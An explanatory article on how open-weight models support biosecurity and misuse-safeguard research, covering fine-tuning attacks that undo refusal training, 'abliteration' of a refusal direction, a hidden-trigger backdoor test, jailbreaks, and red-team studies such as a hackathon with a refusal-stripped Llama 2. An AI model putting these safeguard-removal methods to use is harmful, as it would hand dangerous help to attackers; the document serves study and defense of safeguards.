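# How Research on Biosecurity and Misuse Safeguards Depends on Open-Weight AI Models

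## What are open weights, and which research needs them?

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behavior. A large model has billions of them. Many of the best-known AI products use closed models instead. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and users access the model through a website or a programming interface (API).

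The difference matters to biosecurity because a capable model might help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards around new models after their own testing could not rule that out (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). The same report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Nobody can monitor how people use weights they have already copied. Some people therefore want developers to withhold the weights of capable models, and the argument over this intensified in July 2026. Yet researchers have used open-weight models for much of the public work on preventing misuse. Whether they needed open weights depends on what each kind of research does to a model, and therefore on how developers build one.

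### From raw text to a guarded product

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the prediction was. The gradient of the loss tells the training program which way to nudge each weight so that the error shrinks, and the program nudges them all. One step looks like this:

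θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the nudge. After enough steps, the network can continue almost any text and has learned most of what it will ever know, including virology if the text covered it. One safeguard at this stage is pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes chosen documents before training so that the model never learns their content.

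Fine-tuning repeats the same step on a much smaller dataset to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Refusal training uses fine-tuning to make the model decline harmful requests. Adversarial training adds prompts written to trick the model, so that it learns to decline those too. Unlearning changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. All these safeguards are stored in θ, so once the weights are public, anyone who has them can undermine the safeguards by picking a new L and running the step again.

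Developers add the last layers of safeguards when they deploy a model. They run a closed model with classifiers, usually smaller models that read prompts and answers and block the harmful ones. They can also check who their customers are, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails.

These outer layers don't protect a model once it has been downloaded, because a user who runs it at home can switch off any filter that came with it (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The same paper compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads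 a month. Safeguards for open-weight models therefore have to be built mostly into the training data and the weights, which outsiders cannot access in a closed model.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Anthropic neither offers it for download nor discloses the data and techniques behind it.

Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines, is a current open-weight model. Brodsky reports in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that it has 975 billion parameters (another word for weights), uses 41 billion of them at a time, and has an Apache 2.0 license that lets developers run and fine-tune it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* to the common practice of calling such models "open source", because nobody can reproduce them from scratch without the training data and code.

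A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with both of these and with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. IFM's founder told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for what a truly open release can look like, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

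A safeguard researcher who has only a model's weights may know little about how its developer curated the training data or tested the model for misuse. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten heavily downloaded open-weight language models from 2025. Six mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only one to three sentences. Only gpt-oss came with published tests of what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm. Developers may have done more than they documented, but a researcher cannot easily tell from the weights.

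### A ladder of access

The kind of release only partly determines what a researcher can do, because a developer can grant different levels of access to a closed model. Those levels are roughly as follows.

1. Prompts and outputs. The researcher sends text and reads the reply. A developer can make this much more informative without exposing any internals, for instance by switching off the filters or offering a version without refusal training.
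2. Output probabilities and fine-tuning through a service. Before it produces a token, a model gives every candidate token a probability. A researcher who sees these can estimate directly how likely a harmful answer is, instead of sampling thousands of answers and counting. With a fine-tuning service, the researcher uploads examples and the developer runs the training on its own machines.
3. Activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and answer. At this level the researcher can read them, overwrite them to see what changes, and compute gradients for a loss of their own choosing.
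4. Full weights. The researcher has a copy, can do anything to it, and can keep it.
5. Training data and code. With enough computing power, the researcher can build the model again and change one ingredient.

The order follows a rule of thumb from *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an outsider closer to reproducing the system from scratch. Papers disagree about the boundaries between levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) groups fine-tuning with full access to the internals, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the middle tier. Data and code also do not strictly belong above weights, since a developer could let researchers query its training data without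 ever releasing the model, and most open-weight developers release the model but not the data.

The table shows where common research operations fit on this ladder. The entries for attacks, interpretability (the study of how a network computes its answers) and fine-tuning largely follow the 2024 audit paper, and the rest are based on what each operation involves. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.

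| Research operation | Lowest rung it needs | What can raise or complicate the need |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak testing | Prompts and outputs | Attacks that compute a prompt from gradients need activations and gradients, on the target or on a stand-in |
| Classifier training | Prompts and outputs | A classifier that reads the model's internal state needs activations |
| Interpretability | Activations and gradients | Comparing stages of training needs checkpoints |
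| Unlearning | Activations and gradients, if a service applies the researcher's own loss to the weights; otherwise full weights | Releasing the altered model for others to attack needs full weights |
| Tampering tests | Fine-tuning through a service | Pruning a model or merging it with another normally needs full weights; a service that screens uploads spoils the test |
| Filtering experiments | Training data and code | The researcher must also pay for pretraining |

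Full weights are rarely the minimum access that a study needs. In a 2024 paper on AI audits, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full weights add only the ability to copy the parameters. Tampering research partly supports this, since several studies removed models' safeguards through commercial fine-tuning services.

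Structured access, meaning controlled use of a model or its internals without the weights, could in principle supply most of what the table lists, but developers often offer less. The same paper calls the design of such a service an open research problem, partly because some harmless-looking outputs would let a user reconstruct the weights. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators could often still only send prompts and read outputs, and only for a short time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had a week or less. In practice, an outsider who wants to try a new unlearning method this month downloads an open-weight model.

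### Using open weights and needing them

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined how researchers accessed the models studied in 66 AI safety papers. In 32 papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model. Another 22 used open-source models, 6 used an API, and 6 combined these methods. The sample dates from April 2023 and started from the publications of five AI companies, so it overrepresents research on in-house models. It also covers AI safety in general rather than biosecurity.

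Of 37 papers from industry, 26 used in-house models and 7 used open ones; of 18 academic papers, 1 used an in-house model and 10 used open ones. Where the researchers worked explains a good deal of that difference. But none of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone, whereas a third of the 15 evaluation papers did. Alignment and interpretability work therefore seems to have needed deeper access than an API provides. Company researchers got that access from their employers, while academics used open models because they had no other source.

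A count of published papers can also understate the need for model access, because projects dropped for lack of access produce no papers. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, and 7 of them, all academics, said that access often decided whether a project happened. One described work on how models respond to fine-tuning that would have to be dropped without a practical way to fine-tune.

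A line of safeguard research therefore needs open weights only if it requires more than developers' services provide and no controlled arrangement could supply the rest to the people who would do the work. Those people are hard to identify in advance. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer who admits researchers by priority area may shut out contributions that nobody foresaw.

Even a successful argument of this kind establishes only that the research needs *some* open model, not how capable or recent that model must be. Policy depends on the second question, because nobody can recall the models already in circulation and a decision to withhold weights affects only future ones.

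Some research can use an older or weaker model. For several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers used an open model's gradients to compute the attack, then tried it on the closed model. The open model did not have to be as capable as the closed one. Filtering experiments depend far more on access to the whole training process than on a strong model, so researchers can still use Pythia, a family of small, fully open models from 2023.

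*Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), by the nonprofit Ai2, lists several studies for which Ai2 considers a fully open model essential. Ai2 builds the fully open Olmo models, so it has an obvious interest in saying so. The claim is convincing for a study that used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show how paraphrased copies of test questions inflate a model's apparent progress. It is less convincing for a study of demographic bias in clinical uses, because a researcher could measure some of that bias from outputs alone. Neither study obviously needed the most capable model of its day.

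Other research does need a highly capable model. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One described telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words, then carrying on the conversation in *x* and *y*. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, and the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying the mechanism of something the model could barely do. The same worry applies to testing a safeguard against expert-level help with biology on a model that cannot give such help. Open models have improved a great deal since those interviews, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of the open model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

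## What did open chat models show about safety training?

Refusal training is the safeguard that most users eventually encounter. In 2023 and 2024, researchers, most of them at universities, found that a little fine-tuning undoes this training in open chat models. They worked out much of the reason by examining the models' internals.

### Refusals fade under fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models and counted harmful answers before and after. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI had recently begun letting customers fine-tune through a service. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the harmfulness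 of every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service | Llama-2-7b-Chat, from its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary datasets of instructions and answers that a company might use to make a model more helpful. Fine-tuning on them damaged safety training far less than fine-tuning on the harmful examples did, but people who use such data aren't trying to do any damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may overwrite the earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Their data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

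Screening the fine-tuning data for harmful content would not have solved the problem. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing toxic, and that neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged, raised its harmfulness rate from 0 to 87.3%.

Qi and colleagues did not need model weights for the GPT-3.5 half of this study. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and one of the successful attacks cost less than 20 cents. The service let customers choose only the number of passes over the data. With Llama 2, the researchers could vary other training settings too, and they found that more aggressive settings generally weakened refusals more. The Llama 2 half is also easier to repeat, because nobody can patch the copies already on researchers' disks. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and they warned that any fixes OpenAI made in response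 could stop others from reproducing the GPT-3.5 results.

### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

How can a hundred examples undo safety training that used thousands or even millions? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the answer by comparing chat models with their base models. A base model is what the developer has after pretraining, before any training to refuse. Meta and Google had released both versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, so the researchers could feed a harmful request and part of a harmful answer to each pair and compare what the two versions predicted next. They measured the gap at each position k in the answer:

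D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here x is the request, y₁…yₖ₋₁ is the part of the harmful answer already written, and π is a model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In both pairs, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

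A line of arithmetic shows why training can stop there. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training makes the first token h₁ very unlikely, the product is close to zero, even if the rest of the answer is very likely once h₁ appears. Ordinary training does little to make those later tokens less likely. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces harmful continuations that training could penalize.

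Two further experiments fit this account. When the researchers made the base models, which had no refusal training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. They also made the chat models begin with the opening of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half as that opening got longer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first few tokens of an answer most. Six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

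Comparing the chat and base models required full output probabilities from both. A closed developer could supply those through a service if it were willing to let outsiders query the base model. The fine-tuning measurements also required gradients. For one experiment, even having the weights wasn't enough. The researchers wanted to redo the safety training from scratch so that it affected later parts of the answer, but Meta hadn't published its procedure, so they had to further train the finished chat model instead.

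### One direction inside the model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the activations of open chat models, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for harmful requests and, separately, for harmless ones. The line from one average to the other is a direction in that space.

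The researchers tested whether the direction controls refusal, since a difference between averages could be only a by-product. Erasing the direction from the internal state while the model ran largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga replied that the information could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

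The researchers then made the change permanent by editing the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this cost less than $5 in computing and required no examples of harmful answers. General ability hardly changed. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by a few points at most in the largest model of each family. How well the edit worked could depend on whether the model received the safety instructions that normally accompany it. Edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of a standard set of harmful requests with Meta's default instructions and 79.9% without them, and anyone who runs the model at home can leave them out.

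For this study, the researchers had to read and overwrite the models' activations and then change their weights, which no ordinary service allows. A developer could have allowed this on its own machines, but the claim that refusal works similarly across model families rests on models from four companies, and no single company could have granted access to them all. Arditi had no institutional affiliation, and he and Obeso started the project in a mentoring program for alignment research, so it seems unlikely that a closed lab would have chosen them in advance for privileged access.

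Arditi and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and that nobody knew what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly. Later findings don't make refusals any harder to remove, but they show that a single direction was probably too simple an account of how refusal works. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, although they share a common core. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. So a jailbroken model may still internally represent a request as harmful even when it doesn't refuse.

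### How the result became policy evidence

In their 2023 fine-tuning paper, Qi and colleagues objected to a licensing scheme that US senators were then discussing, because it relied on testing models before deployment and customers can change a model after it has passed. They added that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. In January 2024 the same seven people published a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which advised policymakers to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are open or closed.

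Other readers of this research worried more about open weights. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that downloadable models may become more hazardous as fine-tuning gets cheaper and easier. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) accepted in its 2024 review that users can also fine-tune away some safeguards on closed models, but noted that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards to begin with. By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute was grading companies on resistance to fine-tuning. Its *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek and Meta had released the weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Anthropic and Google kept their frontier weights private and offered fine-tuning of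 models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with some protections.

Those protections weaken the argument that open and closed models carry similar risks. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the uploads, mix refusal examples into every customer's data, test the result, and keep its best model off the service. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. These defenses are imperfect. The researchers also trained a version with a hidden trigger, which gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test questions without the trigger and 63.3% with it. Still, a developer has none of these defenses after releasing a model's weights. The GPT-3.5 result shows that closed models were also vulnerable, but it doesn't show that they were as vulnerable as open ones.

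### How many models have had their refusals removed?

People do remove refusals from released models, and they share the results. The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards:

- 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened or removed the refusals
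- 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run on ordinary computers
- 547 merges of an altered model with another model
- 178 datasets for removing refusals

The best estimate is therefore about 3,500 models, and larger figures mostly count copies. This estimate is approximate because 10a Labs found candidates largely by keyword and used GPT-5 to sort them. Simple searches give higher numbers. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the total at about 7,000, using the search terms "uncensored" and "abliterated" (the usual name for models altered by erasing a refusal direction). A more recent CBS News article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, gives more than 8,000 for "abliterated" alone.

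People published about 89 new originals a month before November 2025. After the release of a tool that automated the work, the rate rose to about 338. Taking a model down does little once others have copied it, and 10a Labs found that each original had been repackaged 2.4 times on average. The company also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend such models. It classed a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware.

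### A model that won't refuse may have little to tell

These experiments showed that refusals on released weights don't last, but they weren't designed to find out whether the models contained dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 grading looked for inappropriate content but didn't assess how realistic the help was or how much harm it could do, and that judging this would take experts in each field. Arditi and colleagues illustrate a successful bypass with a model's made-up exposé about a president's heroin habit, which takes no secret knowledge to write.

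The same gap appears in news coverage. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard used prompts to jailbreak Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model then offered, among other things, "a detailed plan for a bioweapon attack using AI-designed pathogens". Because a fluent model that no longer refuses will offer almost anything, the offer doesn't show that such a plan would be any good, and the article cites no biologist who checked.

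The base Llama-2-7B model, which had not been trained to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test questions. Removing the refusals from the chat version returns it to roughly that state without teaching it any virology. Most of the altered models in circulation probably aren't very capable, since 41% of the entries 10a Labs counted have only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

If removing refusals leaves a highly capable model's general ability almost intact, though, it presumably leaves any dangerous knowledge intact too, and refusal training then offers little protection once the weights are released. Measuring how much a particular model knows requires biosecurity red-teaming, such as RAND's tests in 2026.

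The refusal research does help with that measurement, because a model that refuses a biology question can look as if it doesn't know the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures how closely the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, line up with the refusal direction on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests fairly harmless knowledge related to dangerous knowledge. As the title indicates, requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusal. A high multiple-choice score may therefore come from a model that would have refused the same question in conversation.

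Testers can also remove a model's refusals before questioning it, but this changes other behavior too. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares original and altered models on a betting task that never triggered a refusal. The altered models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The alteration also made the Gemma model express less confidence and the Qwen model more. These results don't suggest that the alteration changes a model's biological knowledge, but an altered model only approximates how the original would behave without refusals.

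### What defenders got out of it

To extend safety training beyond the first few tokens of an answer, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. For attacks that append a computed string of text to the prompt, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model lost little of its usefulness, but it remained vulnerable to deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data.

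Other defenses have built on this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses token depth to evaluate a new training method, and reports that it suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as a standard method in three models, with much of the suppression well past the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the internal signal of harm. Partway through a harmful answer, it inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and the model's activations at those markers clearly showed that the text was harmful. Circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal states away from harmful output, belongs to the same broad line of work. Developing each of these defenses required access to activations or weights, but did not obviously require the strongest model of the day. Much of the 2024 work on token depth used models with 7 billion parameters.

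Closed models may have gained the most from this research. In 2024, Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the new method. The new method taught ordinary tasks nearly as well, with some loss on school mathematics. But it protects a model only if the defender runs the training. OpenAI could build it into a fine-tuning service, while someone with a downloaded model would use ordinary fine-tuning.

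Research on refusal does not fully support either side of the public argument of July 2026. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, wrote in an open letter that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, according to CBS News. Open weights did help people find the vulnerability in refusal training and work out partial fixes, but several of those fixes work best on models whose weights stay private.

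## How has biosecurity red-teaming used open models?

A model that never refuses can still give useless answers, so researchers have to test what information it can provide and whether that would help an attacker. They usually do this by red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker and trying to get harmful help from a system. In biosecurity, the term covers three kinds of study. Some researchers remove a model's safeguards, or train it for harm, and measure what it can then do. Some run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of biology questions or tasks for an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps). Others run trials in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help.

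Only the tests on altered models clearly require access to the weights. A benchmark needs little more than prompts and outputs, as long as the model answers, and a trial needs participants and perhaps a laboratory. But these kinds of test overlap. For example, an early study used both an altered model and human participants.

### A hackathon with an altered Llama 2

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023) examined what would happen if a developer released a model much more capable than those of the day. The researchers simulated such a model using Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. A future model with excellent safeguards would presumably refuse every dangerous request. Llama-2-70B had imperfect safeguards but could be expected to refuse openly malicious requests, so the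 researchers told 17 people at an MIT hackathon to act as bioterrorists who never hide their aims, and to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They chose that virus because immunity to its modern descendants makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

Participants questioned two versions of the model in parallel, Meta's chat model and a version nicknamed "Spicy". Independent developers had fine-tuned Spicy to answer anything, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers. Participants had one to three hours and could also search the web. Afterwards the researchers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

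Meta's version of Llama-2-70B almost always refused the openly malicious requests, while the version altered to remove refusals nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. No participant collected everything on any route through the checklist, although one came very close, and all of them lost a good deal of time to invented citations and facts. The researchers put the cost of removing the refusals at $200, compared with roughly $3–6 million to rent the computing power to train Llama-2-70B. Training the model further on virology cost them about $20 more and made no appreciable difference.

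The study had no group that used only the internet. Every participant had both models and a search engine, so the results don't show how much they would have found without a model. The experiment compared a model that refuses with one that complies, and participants could be expected to prefer the one that complies. It did not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than with other resources.

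Gopal and colleagues expected this objection and replied that they weren't claiming the information was unavailable elsewhere, only that a model makes it easier to find, understand and judge, and that ease affects what people attempt. That is plausible, but without a control group they couldn't show how much easier the model makes it. They also reported that the altered model could guide a user along the most accessible route in half an hour if the user could recognize and ignore its mistakes, which probably requires already knowing a fair amount of biology.

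In 2024 the research organization RAND published a study that included the missing comparison. It compared teams planning a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model, and found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. But the teams with a model had to get around its refusals, so the result is less informative about a model altered to remove them. Neither study measured what a model without safeguards adds to a web search.

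The MIT group concluded that releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would spread dangerous capabilities however well the developer had safeguarded it. Its claim that people can cheaply remove refusals has held up well. The group also extrapolated from Llama 2 that later models would have enough knowledge to be dangerous, which could not be tested until those models existed.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

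Two years later, OpenAI tested a stronger open model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argue that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker will modify the model first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could by modifying it themselves.

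The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. It kept its general abilities. They then improved its skill in the relevant biology by teaching it to use a web browser better and training it on public biology datasets, material prepared with outside experts, and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They also trained it on questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

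On a set of long-form questions covering the stages of a biological attack, the released, safety-trained model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The altered model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%, so testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model could answer the questions.

The other results were less dramatic:

- Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model tested in a version without refusals, altered gpt-oss was one point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two were about level on average.
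- Compared with other open models, it was generally the strongest, but often by little. On SecureBio's tests it averaged 3 to 5 points more than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.
- Compared with human experts, it still fell short at finding faults in laboratory protocols, despite the training aimed at exactly this.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI set two questions for the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the company's "High" level, at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released the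 model but not the altered versions.

This is a much better test of an open model than counting refusals, but it has weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues name most of them. The tests mainly used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide. More elaborate tools, or further training on documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

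I would be more concerned about the second question, whether a model adds much to what is already available.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Later developers have also compared their models with existing open ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) judges a coding model from Meta safe to release partly because it scored at or below similar open models on chemical and biological tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its model with twelve open ones. Both baselines include gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had itself measured against the open models of 2025.

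OpenAI didn't need open weights for any of this, since it had its own copy. Outsiders can now attack the same model with other data and methods, and may find something OpenAI missed. They can't repeat the original attack exactly, because it relied on internal datasets and training software, and OpenAI described it only in outline.

### RAND's tests in 2026

Outside researchers have since tested newer models. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that her team had evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". Removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap, and she thought many capable actors could do it.

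The finding on capability fits other evidence. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for refusals in biology, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by four months in May 2026. The finding on cost may depend on the method and the model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that erasing a model's capacity to refuse is uncertain at frontier scale and often makes the model worse. Guerra didn't say in the interview whether her team had removed refusals this way or by fine-tuning. She also named no models and gave no scores or prices, so her summary is hard to compare with OpenAI's numbers.

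Guerra cautioned that getting information out of a model is one small step towards an attack, and that an attacker would still face technical, operational and motivational barriers. Researchers cannot easily test the whole path, so they rely on tests like these, which cover only parts of it. In August 2026 she told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

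### When closed models refuse the test

Many of these snapshots come from benchmarks, which outsiders can also run on closed models. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), for example, covers four closed models and no open ones. Benchmarking becomes difficult when a closed model detects a dangerous question and refuses to answer it.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can design pieces of DNA that fit together, disguise a DNA sequence from the checks that suppliers run on orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. The researchers tested eight models ten times on each of these three tasks. Six models were closed, and two, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, had open weights. The researchers also paid biologists with programming experience to attempt the same tasks without AI, for up to five hours each. The table shows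 average scores for five of the models and for the biologists, where 1.00 is perfect.

| | Weights | DNA design | Evading order checks | Robot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 1.00 (refused over half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
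| Human experts | – | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The missing scores are all on the most worrying task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused every attempt at it, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, although the researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. These refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they prevent outsiders from measuring how capable the models are. The scores exclude refused attempts, so Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on DNA design comes from fewer than half of its runs. Both open models, by contrast, produced usable scores on all three tasks.

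Every model with a usable score beat the median human expert, but this comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. Liu and colleagues point out that the study required code, whereas a biologist would normally do some of this work by hand or with dedicated design software. Several experts lost marks through programming errors. The researchers checked one result outside the simulator. In three laboratory runs, a robot correctly assembled standard test DNA using code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, after a person had passed error messages back to the model.

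The nonprofit SaferAI met the same obstacle when it compared GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. As The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, and it was only a few months behind the other two models on cyber and biology tasks.

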